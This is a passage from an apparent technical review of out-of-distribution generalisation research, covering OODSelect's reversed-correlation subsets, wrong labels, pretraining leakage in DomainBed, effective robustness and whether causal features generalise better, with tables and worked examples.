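For each dataset, they looked for the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The shares below are calculated from the counts of examples, and the last column gives the rank correlation on the same subset.

| OOD test data | Subset | Share | *R*, all examples | *R*, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
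| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 of 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 of 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 250 of 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues' headline result is for chest X-rays, where they report that the correlation falls from 0.86 to −0.60. Their detailed results, used in the table, give −0.46 for a subset of the same size, with a standard error of 0.14. The sign is the same, but the difference shows that the figures at the largest sizes aren't very stable. The reversal is much stronger in smaller X-ray subsets, with a correlation of −0.99 for 30,000 images, 42% of the test set.

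PACS hardly counts as a reversal. Its correlation of −0.30 has a standard error of 0.17, and the rank correlation on the same 250 sketches is positive. The researchers warn that a set this small may not be informative. The rank correlation is also positive for the 60,000 images from hospital 5 in the table. The largest subset there with a rank correlation of −0.3 or lower has 15,000 images, about a tenth of the test set. The researchers introduced the rank correlation to check whether outliers drove the results, and they concluded that their findings were unchanged. That is true of the chest X-rays, their main example, but not of every dataset.

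Some of the other subsets may be smaller than necessary. The search went from 25,000 online comments straight to 50,000, where the correlation was back to 0.98, so the true limit could be anywhere between those sizes. The search also seems to miss good subsets sometimes. At hospital 4, the correlation was −0.91 with 1,000 images, 0.07 with 2,500 and −0.99 with 5,000, which suggests that it missed one at 2,500.

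### What the controls rule out

Random subsets kept a positive correlation, so a smaller test set isn't enough to produce a reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the examples that the models most often got wrong, to check whether OODSelect simply picks hard examples.

| Test data and subset size | OODSelect | Random | Most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
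| Chest X-rays, 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Chest X-rays, 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5, 500 | −0.87 | 0.82 | −0.51 |
| Terra Incognita, 1,500 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS, 250 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

They summarise the last column as a correlation near zero that rarely reverses. The comparison supports them at large sizes, where the 30,000 hardest X-rays have a weakly positive correlation and OODSelect's 30,000 have one of −0.99. It is less convincing at small sizes. For up to 1,000 X-rays the correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because every model gets all of those images wrong, which leaves no variation in the scores to correlate with anything. Once the set is large enough for the scores to vary, the correlation becomes clearly negative on the chest X-rays and at hospital 5.

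A random split of the models can put similar ones, such as a ResNet with 50 layers and one with 152, on both sides. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with each model family on only one side. They used ResNets, for instance, either to choose the examples or to test them, but not both. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions held. Their example is again the chest X-rays, where the reversal is strongest.

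They also used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to select the OOD images least similar to the training images. The correlations were usually positive, such as 0.52 for ten PACS sketches, so unfamiliar images are not enough to reverse the trend.

### What a selected subset can prove

OODSelect chooses examples that lower the correlation, so a low correlation on them isn't a discovery by itself. Testing the examples on separate models partly addresses this objection. If the selection had only fit chance patterns in the models used to choose the examples, the correlation should have returned towards zero in the test models. It stayed strongly negative on most of the datasets, so other models trained on the same data also tend to do worse on these examples when their ID accuracy is higher.

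But the researchers divided the models, not the examples, so they evaluated the test models on the same X-rays that the search had selected. A stricter test would be to find some property of the selected images, use it to select new ones from the same hospital, and check whether the trend reverses there too.

The size of a subset is also easy to misread. If one uses plain percentages, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset is an average over its examples:

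$$\mathrm{cov}\!\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\ \tfrac{1}{S}\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{s}\right)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j\in \mathbf{s}}\mathrm{cov}\!\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\ \mathbf{z}_j\right)$$

Here **z**ⱼ is the column of right and wrong answers for example *j*. The total can be negative even when most terms are positive or zero.

Suppose a test set has 100 equally common types of example. Each extra point of ID accuracy lowers accuracy by one point on 30 of them and raises it by one point on the other 70. A subset with all 30 of the first kind and 29 of the second still has a falling trend. It covers 59% of the data, although the better models do worse on only 30%. OOD accuracy on this subset falls by only about 0.02 points for each point of ID accuracy, yet the correlation is −1 if nothing else varies. So the 77% for chest X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of the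 patients. It would be more useful to report how many patients they do worse on, and by how much.

### Wrong labels

Mislabelled test examples produce a reversal without any spurious feature. Take a task with two classes, and a model that is right about 70% of the images. On an image with the wrong label, the model gets credit only when it makes a mistake, so it scores 30% on such images. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 10%. (Sanyal and colleagues' reversal came from wrong labels in the training data, whereas here the test labels alone are enough.)

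A few wrong labels can reverse the trend. Suppose 5% of the test images have wrong labels and every model gets another 45% right. On these images, which make up half of the test set, the 70% model scores 93% and the 90% model scores 91%. The better model scores lower only because it matches fewer of the wrong labels.

Wrong labels are a particular concern for the chest X-rays, because software extracted the OOD collection's labels from radiologists' written reports. Salaudeen and colleagues cite the control with the hardest examples as evidence that their method doesn't confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty such as uniform label noise. But good models usually disagree with a wrong label, so mislabelled images should be common among the hardest ones. The chest X-rays and hospital 5, two of the datasets where the hardest images show a clear reversal, are also among the three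 with the largest selected subsets. The control therefore rules out that OODSelect only collects the hardest images, but it doesn't establish how much wrong labels contribute.

To check this further, radiologists could relabel a sample of the selected X-rays, or the team could run the same search on held-out images from the training hospitals. If the search on those images found reversed subsets of about the same size, the shift between hospitals couldn't be the main cause.

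A change in the mix of labels looks unlikely to explain the chest X-ray result. A poorly trained model may give every image the same answer, and it would look better than a good model on a subset full of images with that answer. But 39% of the selected X-rays are labeled "no finding", compared with 38% of all the X-rays, so the selection barely changed the mix.

### What the selected examples have in common

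At location L46 in Terra Incognita, the photographs left out of the subset resemble the training data, showing bobcats in daylight and in the centre of the frame. In the selected photographs, some bobcats are partly hidden and some are shown in infrared. A model that relies on daylight might do badly on these, but hidden animals are harder for any model, so we can't identify a spurious feature from the pictures alone.

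Using patient information that comes with the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the selected images and the whole test set in sex, race, support devices and a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs. The share with such a condition was 68% in the selection and 61% overall. Support devices include chest tubes, so the difference in support devices is the closest link to the original example of the collapsed lung. But that difference doesn't show that models used the devices as a cue, or that the devices misled them.

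The researchers used language and vision models to describe what set the selected photographs apart. The descriptions included frost and motion blur for the wildlife pictures, which is plausible, and "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a set of ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers call these descriptions inconsistent and say that they don't capture relations between features and labels. They also note that models can use patterns that people can't see or name, in which case no description would help.

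Subsets chosen at different sizes overlap more than expected by chance, even though each search started from scratch. This supports the view that the reversal comes from particular images. Those images could share a misleading feature, or they could be mislabeled.

In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling different examples. In the abstract of the conference version they write "can be", which fits the evidence better. On at least the chest X-rays and the online comments, a strong overall correlation hides many examples with the opposite trend. The cause of that trend is still unknown.

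Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a feature can be spurious even if it helps across the whole test set, because real data often have the same bias in training and testing. If most people in an occupation are of one gender in both, a model that relies on gender will do well on average but fail on the people who don't fit the pattern. Some researchers would say that such a feature isn't spurious. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but the model fails on those people under either definition.

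### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar vision-language models can classify images without any training on the dataset in question, by comparing each image with a written description of each class. This is called zero-shot classification. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on the selected subsets and generally found strong positive correlations with ID accuracy. These are the weakest they found on each dataset:

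| Dataset | Lowest correlation on selected examples |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
| PACS | 0.78 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |

They caution against reading this as robustness to spurious correlations. Nobody trained these models specifically on the ID data, so both sets of images may be equally unfamiliar to them. Alternatively, the models may have seen all of the images in training, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, the comparison is not between familiar and unfamiliar data.

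The result bears on whether wrong labels explain the reversal, though the researchers don't use it this way. A wrong label is wrong for every model, so if most of the selected images were mislabelled, better zero-shot models should also have scored lower on them. They scored higher, which suggests that the reversal has something to do with what the other models learned from their training data.

The argument works only if the zero-shot models differ in how well they can tell the classes apart. On tissue slides and X-rays, many of them may perform close to chance. Two such models can differ in accuracy just because one predicts "tumour" more often, and if both sets of images contain the same share of tumours, accuracy on one set will rise and fall with accuracy on the other. This could produce a correlation of 1.00 on Camelyon17.

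### When the reversal is invisible without labels

A hospital that wants to use an existing model usually has plenty of new images but few labels for them. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues compared ten methods meant to predict a model's accuracy in this situation. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its predictions and the true accuracies was above 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions. On three datasets with strong spurious correlations, the test data were the subgroup on which models are least accurate. Only one method was effective on Waterbirds, one on CheXpert and none on the celebrity portraits.

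Some of these failures have a simpler cause. Every image in such a subgroup has the same label, such as "blond" for the blond men in the portraits. One of the methods compares the mix of labels a model predicts with the mix in the validation data. The better a model recognises blond men, the further its predictions move from that mix, and the lower its score from the method. The method's rank correlation on the portraits is −0.92.

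Yu and colleagues tested whether single-label groups alone explained the low correlations. They applied five methods that don't need a variety of labels to each of the seven classes in PACS separately. Each class also has only one label, but isn't defined by a strong spurious correlation. The rank correlation, averaged over the five methods, ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the classes. The same methods average 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on the portraits and −0.50 on CheXpert.

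Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. The comparison supports this, though PACS differs from the other three datasets in many ways, and the comparison includes only 30 models for each of those three. The methods also fail for other reasons, since none of the ten was effective on Terra Incognita or on the wildlife photographs in WILDS.

They suggest that misplaced confidence causes the problem. A model that has learned to connect blond hair with women tends to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method that takes confidence as a sign of accuracy will then rate the model highly on the people it misclassifies.

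## Pretraining as a rival explanation of high scores

Vision-language models are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which images they were trained on. Most entries on domain-generalisation leaderboards have a milder form of the same problem. When photographs are the held-out domain in PACS, a DomainBed network trains on the paintings, cartoons and sketches, but it starts from weights that already classify ImageNet's photographs. The experiment therefore treats photographs as a new domain even though the network was pretrained on photographs.

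Pretraining can therefore be a second reason a benchmark fails to test generalisation. ERM could score highly because spurious features still help in the test domain, as on a misspecified split, or because the "unseen" domain resembles data the network learned from during pretraining.

Besides using a pretrained network zero-shot, researchers can adapt it to a new task in two main ways. Fine-tuning updates all the weights, while linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new last layer.

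### Effective robustness

Pretraining might make a model more robust or just more accurate everywhere. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues calculate effective robustness, a model's height above the line, as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

where β(*x*) is the OOD accuracy that the line for ordinary models predicts at ID accuracy *x*.

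If ordinary models lose 0.45 on the probit scale, like the CIFAR-10 classifiers discussed earlier, then a model with 95% ID accuracy is expected to have 88.4% OOD accuracy. A pretrained model with 95% ID accuracy and 91% OOD accuracy therefore has an effective robustness of 2.6 percentage points.

EfficientNet-L2 is a large network trained using 300 million extra images. At its ID accuracy, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2. The actual drop was 7.5 points, so the network's effective robustness is 1.1 points.

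A model can have high effective robustness and still be useless. The classifier described earlier, which answers at random half the time, has an effective robustness of about 16 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy from adding a robustness method to a given model. Networks trained against adversarial examples averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without that training.

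In Taori and colleagues' study, only extra training data raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did so unevenly. A ResNet trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. Another ResNet, trained on the same 300 million images as EfficientNet-L2, had an effective robustness of −0.23. Taori and colleagues also shrank ImageNet by up to a factor of 32 and, separately, cut the number of classes. Both changes affected accuracy, but neither affected effective robustness. So the kind of data probably matters more than the quantity, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

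The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's classes as paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Some models trained on extra data reached an effective robustness of 29.1 points there. Large web collections presumably contain many such images, so ImageNet-R would be much less of a shift for those models, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

### What pretraining does to the line

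Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The pretrained networks did better on both the ID and OOD test sets in every task shown. On CIFAR-10.2 and the FMoW satellite images, they were further up the same line as the networks trained from scratch, so pretraining gave them higher scores but no effective robustness.

On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, the separate line that the fine-tuned networks follow shifted with weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights. Miller and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that pretraining on ImageNet helps with an unfamiliar camera position because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints. They suggest it would help little on FMoW, because satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

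Zero-shot models deviated from the usual line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. CIFAR-10's classes are a subset of ImageNet's, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images by restricting their outputs to the relevant classes. These networks formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets, as expected of models that had not learned CIFAR-10's quirks by training on it. But they still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2, so part of the usual drop must come from its images being harder. Two zero-shot CLIP models were only slightly above the usual line. Linear probes generally deviated from it less than zero-shot models did, and Miller and colleagues cite concurrent work in which models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning went on.

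### Robust compared with what?

Effective robustness is easy to interpret when every model has the same training data, but when the training data differs, "in-distribution" no longer means the same thing for each model. Miller and colleagues still call the CIFAR-10 test set in-distribution for a network pretrained on ImageNet, though they acknowledge that the extra data changes the meaning of the term. One of their OOD test sets, CINIC-10, consists of ImageNet images, so it is arguably closer to that network's training data than CIFAR-10 is.

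This can greatly distort the measure. Suppose model A trains on hospital P and gets 90% there and 75% at hospital Q, while model B trains on Q and gets 90% there and 75% at P. If the other models in the study all trained on P and lose as much on the probit scale as A does, their line predicts 53% at Q for a model with 75% at P. B gets 90%, so its effective robustness is 37 points. But B loses as much accuracy as A outside the hospital it trained on, and in a study that took Q as the ID hospital, A would appear to be the robust one.

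A model pretrained on scans from both hospitals would also sit above the line. How far above would partly depend on how much the pretraining data resembled Q. This distance is useful for choosing a model for Q, but it is little help in predicting whether the model would work well at a hospital that resembles nothing in its training data.

### Fine-tuned language models and agreement

The line survives in some newer kinds of model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests CLIP on images and GPT2, OPT and Llama2 on text. The study concerns the use of agreement between models to estimate OOD accuracy without labels, as in one of the methods in ODP-Bench. Earlier work had found that when accuracies fall on a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other falls on nearly the same one:

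$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + b$$

with the same *a* and *b* as for accuracy. A developer can fit this line on unlabelled OOD data and use it to convert each model's ID accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy.

Models fine-tuned briefly from the same pretrained network may be too similar for their agreement to predict OOD accuracy. If they make the same mistakes on the new data, they keep agreeing while their accuracy falls. Suppose accuracy drops by 0.45 on the probit scale but agreement drops by only 0.05. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the predicted OOD accuracy is then 94.5%, but the actual OOD accuracy is 88.4%.

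The team varied one source of difference between runs at a time. The figures below are average prediction errors, as a percentage of the true score.

| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10, corrupted images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
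| Random 10% of the training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only random starting weights for the last layer reliably made the two lines match. With the other two sources, agreement was nearly equal on ID and OOD data, as in the example. For networks trained from scratch over many passes, the source of the difference hardly mattered.

ID and OOD accuracy were strongly correlated across linear-probed CLIP models on most of the image benchmarks, though Camelyon17 was again an exception. On question answering and text classification, language models pretrained on different text collections all fell on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy. In earlier work on images, by contrast, networks with different pretraining could have different OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy.

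However, these lines are weak evidence about spurious features, because runs that share a pretrained network may all depend on a misleading feature to a similar degree, as in the equal-weights example. The experiments on single language models used GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, which are small by current standards, so they don't show what happens in much larger models that aren't fine-tuned for the task.

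### Do ImageNet weights leak the test domain?

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that DomainBed's standard starting point, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with labels, leaks information about the test domains. Their main evidence is a comparison on this network between linear probing, which keeps the pretrained weights frozen, and fine-tuning, both by ERM. With enough training data, fine-tuning should do better, because it can adapt the whole network. If the frozen network does as well, most of the score must come from pretraining.

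The last column gives each domain's distance from ImageNet (the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature statistics of two image collections).

| Test domain | Last layer only | Whole network | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photographs | 79.7 | 75.7 | 57 |
| Office-Home, art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 62 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 77.7 | 73.9 | 78 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 50.3 | 51.1 | 92 |
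| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 | 104 |
| PACS, art paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 | 128 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 | 149 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 | 210 |

The frozen network wins or ties on the domains most similar to ImageNet and loses badly on the least similar ones. Yu and colleagues also found that accuracy on four photographic or artistic test domains rose as they froze more of the network.

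This is good evidence that pretrained features account for much of the score on photograph-like domains, but weaker evidence that the test images leaked into the training data. Fine-tuning can also damage features that would have worked well on any domain, a possibility Yu and colleagues mention in their discussion. On PACS's sketches, fine-tuning adds 31 points, so pretraining can't explain the whole score there.

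The team then tried self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without category labels. With one such method, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning beat linear probing on all four Office-Home domains, averaging 57.3% against 43.4%. They interpret this as a sign of less leakage. But linear probing had averaged 67.9% with the original weights, so the new features may just be harder for a single layer to use. A self-supervised network has also still seen the pretraining images.

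### The revised protocol and its rankings

Yu and colleagues propose that researchers start from self-supervised or random weights and test each trained model on several domains instead of one. Testing on several domains limits the damage if someone tunes on test data, because one choice of settings then has to suit all of them. On one group of NICO++ domains, choosing settings on the test data raised accuracy by 0.49 points with one test domain, 0.23 with two and 0.10 with three. The average gain can't increase when domains are combined, because one shared choice of settings can't beat the best separate choice for each domain.

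They reran ten methods on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet. The table shows ERM's average accuracy and the other methods' differences from it, with ranks in brackets. SWAD averages a network's weights over a stretch of training, and Fishr is designed to make the variance of the gradients the same in every domain.

| Method | Labelled ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, vision transformer |
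|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| SWAD | +3.3 (1) | +3.3 (1) | +2.0 (1) |
| CORAL | +1.3 (2) | +2.1 (3) | +0.1 (3) |
| Fishr | +0.6 (3) | −0.3 (8) | 0.0 (6) |
| SagNet | +0.6 (4) | −0.5 (9) | −0.6 (9) |
| Mixup | 0.0 (5) | +0.6 (4) | +0.1 (4) |
| RSC | −0.6 (7) | +2.2 (2) | +0.2 (2) |
| Group DRO | −2.0 (8) | −0.8 (10) | −0.5 (8) |
| IRM | −2.1 (9) | −0.2 (7) | −0.2 (7) |
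| MMD | −3.8 (10) | +0.2 (5) | −4.8 (10) |

Some of these changes in rank are less significant than they look. RSC rises from seventh to second on the vision transformer, but it leads ERM by only 0.2 points. SagNet's fall to ninth in the middle column seems to be partly due to an error, because its Office-Home scores in the appendix average 61.2%, while the leaderboard lists 59.2%. The higher figure would put it seventh.

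The columns also differ in more than pretraining. Most of the first column comes from older published results, and the new runs used a different learning-rate schedule, ten random trials per setting instead of twenty, and longer training on DomainNet. MMD recovered in the middle column mostly because of tuning. Yu and colleagues lowered the range of its penalty because the training loss otherwise didn't fall, and its DomainNet score then rose from 23.4% to 39.3%.

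They also compared the rankings with those of networks trained from scratch and found rank correlations of 0.26 for the labelled ImageNet weights and 0.58 and 0.60 for the two kinds of self-supervised weights. They take this as support for using self-supervised weights as a substitute for training from scratch. The direction of the difference is plausible, but with ten methods, a rank correlation below about 0.65 can't be distinguished from zero at the 5% level.

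### Splitting the test data by what the network already knew

Newer methods often start from CLIP, whose pretraining data are far larger and more varied than ImageNet. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how much of these methods' success depends on that pretraining in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They first found each test image's nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images, but the similarity between the two images only weakly predicted accuracy.

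A better predictor was how well the network had already connected the image with its correct label. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, so one can measure this connection by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

Here *f*_I is the image encoder, *f*_T is the text encoder, *I* is the test image, and *T* is a caption with the correct class filled in, such as "a photo of a dog." The team computed the score before any fine-tuning.

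They discarded images that scored below 0.15, where too many labels were wrong, and the few above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if the score was above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if it was below. They chose 0.21 because accuracy starts to climb there, but concede that the choice is somewhat subjective.

Teterwak and colleagues trained each method on the full DomainBed datasets and scored it on the two parts separately. The scores are averages over five datasets. MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, CLIPood does something similar with its weights and outputs, and MPA averages weights over training, much like SWAD. The last row comes from a network that was also trained on the target domain.

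| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO and MPA combined | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Trained on the target too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

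Every method does far worse on the second part. ERM also does worse overall than the same kind of network with no fine-tuning, so ordinary training on the other domains destroyed more useful knowledge than it added. (The team used recommended settings for each method and didn't search for better ones, which may have hurt ERM.)

The names of the two parts overstate what the alignment score can show. Alignment measures whether the network already links an image to its correct label, which is close to measuring whether it already classifies the image correctly. It doesn't show whether similar images were in the pretraining data. Poorly aligned images also tend to show the object small in a busy scene, which makes them harder for any model. Even the network trained on the target domain scores 15 points lower on them.

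Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, also accounts for much of CLIPood's average shortfall against the target-trained network. With it included, CLIPood trails by 6.3 points on the well-aligned images and 18.7 on the poorly aligned ones. Without it, the shortfall shrinks to 0.4 and 7.6 points but is still larger on the poorly aligned images.

### Does pretraining explain the near-tie?

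Pretraining explains a large part of the absolute scores. On NICO++, ERM reaches 77.5% when it starts from weights pretrained on labelled ImageNet data and 49.1% when it starts from random weights. On DomainNet, the figures are 40.9% and 33.3%, though the training schedules differed.

All the methods on a leaderboard share the same starting weights, so the lack of a gap between ERM and the specialised methods is a separate matter. Pretraining could still hide a gap, for instance by supplying good features that leave IRM or CORAL nothing to fix. If so, their advantage should appear without pretraining. Yu and colleagues tested this on the two datasets large enough for it. The table again gives differences from ERM.

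| Method, from random weights | DomainNet | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +4.2 | +6.2 |
| Mixup | +1.2 | +9.7 |
| RSC | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Fishr | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| IRM | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| SagNet | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| MMD | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| CORAL | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Group DRO | −4.0 | +0.8 |

The methods that look for something stable across domains gained almost nothing. CORAL had led on both datasets with labelled ImageNet weights, but it lost that lead. It also trails ERM on the poorly aligned images, where pretraining helps least. So pretraining doesn't seem to be the reason these methods do no better than ERM.

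Pretraining does hide some other differences. Mixup leads ERM on NICO++ by 1.4 points with labelled ImageNet weights and by 9.7 without them. But Mixup and SWAD are general ways to make a network fit its training data less closely, and they may well raise ID accuracy by a similar amount. The leaderboards list only OOD accuracy, so one can't use them to calculate effective robustness or tell whether these methods moved networks off the line or just along it.

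Misspecified splits would explain why invariance methods gain nothing even when trained from random weights. Weak methods or poor tuning would produce the same result, and nobody has established that the DomainNet and NICO++ splits are misspecified.

The two explanations can also work together. A network that already recognises birds from pretraining can rely less on the background, so ERM could score well even on a well-specified split. Separating the effects would require running the same methods with and without pretraining on splits where relying on a spurious feature is known to lower accuracy. Neither Yu's team nor Teterwak's included such splits.

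## What leaderboard gains show and how to build a test that fits the claim

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from ERM's strong results. Some recommend simply raising ID accuracy, because using every feature that helps in training seldom hurts a model under natural shifts. Others, including Salaudeen and colleagues, reply that the benchmarks leave out the shifts where it would hurt.

### The case for using every feature

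The broadest evidence for raising ID accuracy comes from Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks and formed 172 pairs of a training dataset and an OOD test dataset. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. The networks differed in augmentation, amount of training data and whether fine-tuning updated the whole network or only its last layer.

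Among the 172 pairs, Wenzel and colleagues found none where OOD accuracy systematically fell as ID accuracy rose, though on many it didn't clearly rise either. Of their measurements on ID data, which included resistance to adversarial examples, the error rate best predicted OOD error. DeiT, a vision transformer, had the lowest average error on both ID data (10.1%) and OOD data (36.4%), while DenseNet, a convolutional network, had the highest on both (14.5% and 44.3%). They therefore advise practitioners to focus mainly on reducing ID error.

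They also found that accuracy on other OOD datasets from the same task predicted OOD accuracy more reliably than ID accuracy did. The advice to watch ID accuracy therefore best suits people who have data from only one distribution.

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), used tabular data, where features can be deleted. Their 16 tasks include predicting income, voting, diabetes and hospital readmission. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences the feature. They also defined a wider "arguably causal" set. Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, four are causal (sex, education, marital status and former smoking), and the wider set has 17, including obesity and diet. Neither set includes consequences of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

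They trained 42,000 models and selected them by ID validation accuracy. On all 16 tasks, the models trained on all features had the best ID and OOD accuracy, up to error bars. On seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common label. Five tasks had features that were clearly consequences of the target, and adding these to the causal features improved OOD accuracy on all five. In the eight tasks where the comparison was possible, IRM and four other causal methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

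This comes closer to the definition of a well-specified split than a correlation does, because it includes models that can't use the suspect features. If the causal features were also the core features, all 16 splits would be misspecified.

### Causal features that were not stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute that condition. They re-examined three tasks where the causal models had fallen furthest behind. Several features in the causal set, such as race and place of birth in the income data, related to the target in ways that changed a lot between domains. For many of the non-causal features, that relation barely changed, so deleting them removed reliable information. Machlanski and colleagues suspect that some features were wrongly classified as causal or that unmeasured factors influenced the target.

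One of Nastl and Hardt's own results supports this. When they predicted whether a student would answer a question correctly, OOD accuracy improved after they removed the feature that records which skill the question tests. The skill surely affects the answer, but this effect probably differed between domains, which would make the skill a causal feature but not a core one.

Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial example in which the smaller set of features wins:

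$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

Here *x* is the feature they call causal, **r** contains the other features, and the noise has variance 1. In training, *s* = 1. A model that uses all the features does better on the test when *s* = 1 there, and a model that uses only *x* does better when *s* = −1.

One can work out where the order changes. Suppose **r** has mean zero and is independent of *x*, and let *B*² be the variance of **b**ᵀ**r**. The mean squared errors are then

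$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2B^2, \qquad\qquad x \text{ only: } 1 + s^2B^2$$

These are equal at *s* = ½, whatever the value of *B*. With *B* = 1, the errors are 1 and 2 if nothing changes, and 5 and 2 after a full reversal. (In the equation **r** feeds into *y* just as *x* does, so the example is really about stable and unstable features, not about causes.)

Nastl and Hardt say that the assumptions of causal theory are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, and that people who recommend causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods work. They don't claim to have refuted the theory. To explain why models using all the features did best, they observe that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs. In Colored MNIST, every combination of digit, colour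 and label occurs in every domain, so the domains are also reweightings of one another. But the weights there depend on the label as well, and the best classifier reverses between domains. Their observation therefore applies to shifts where using every feature is safe, which are not the shifts in dispute.

### Typical shifts and harmful shifts

Both sides can be right, because one claim is about the shifts people usually meet and the other is about the shifts that do damage. In the earlier example with one core and one spurious feature, suppose a developer supplies a model to ten new hospitals. The spurious feature keeps 70% of its strength at nine of them and reverses at the tenth.

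| | Nine ordinary hospitals | The tenth hospital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-feature predictor | 88.5% | 50.0% | 84.7% |
| Core-only predictor | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The all-feature predictor has the better average accuracy but does no better than chance at the tenth hospital. It would usually score higher in a study that sampled hospitals at random, though patients at that hospital would have no reason to prefer it.

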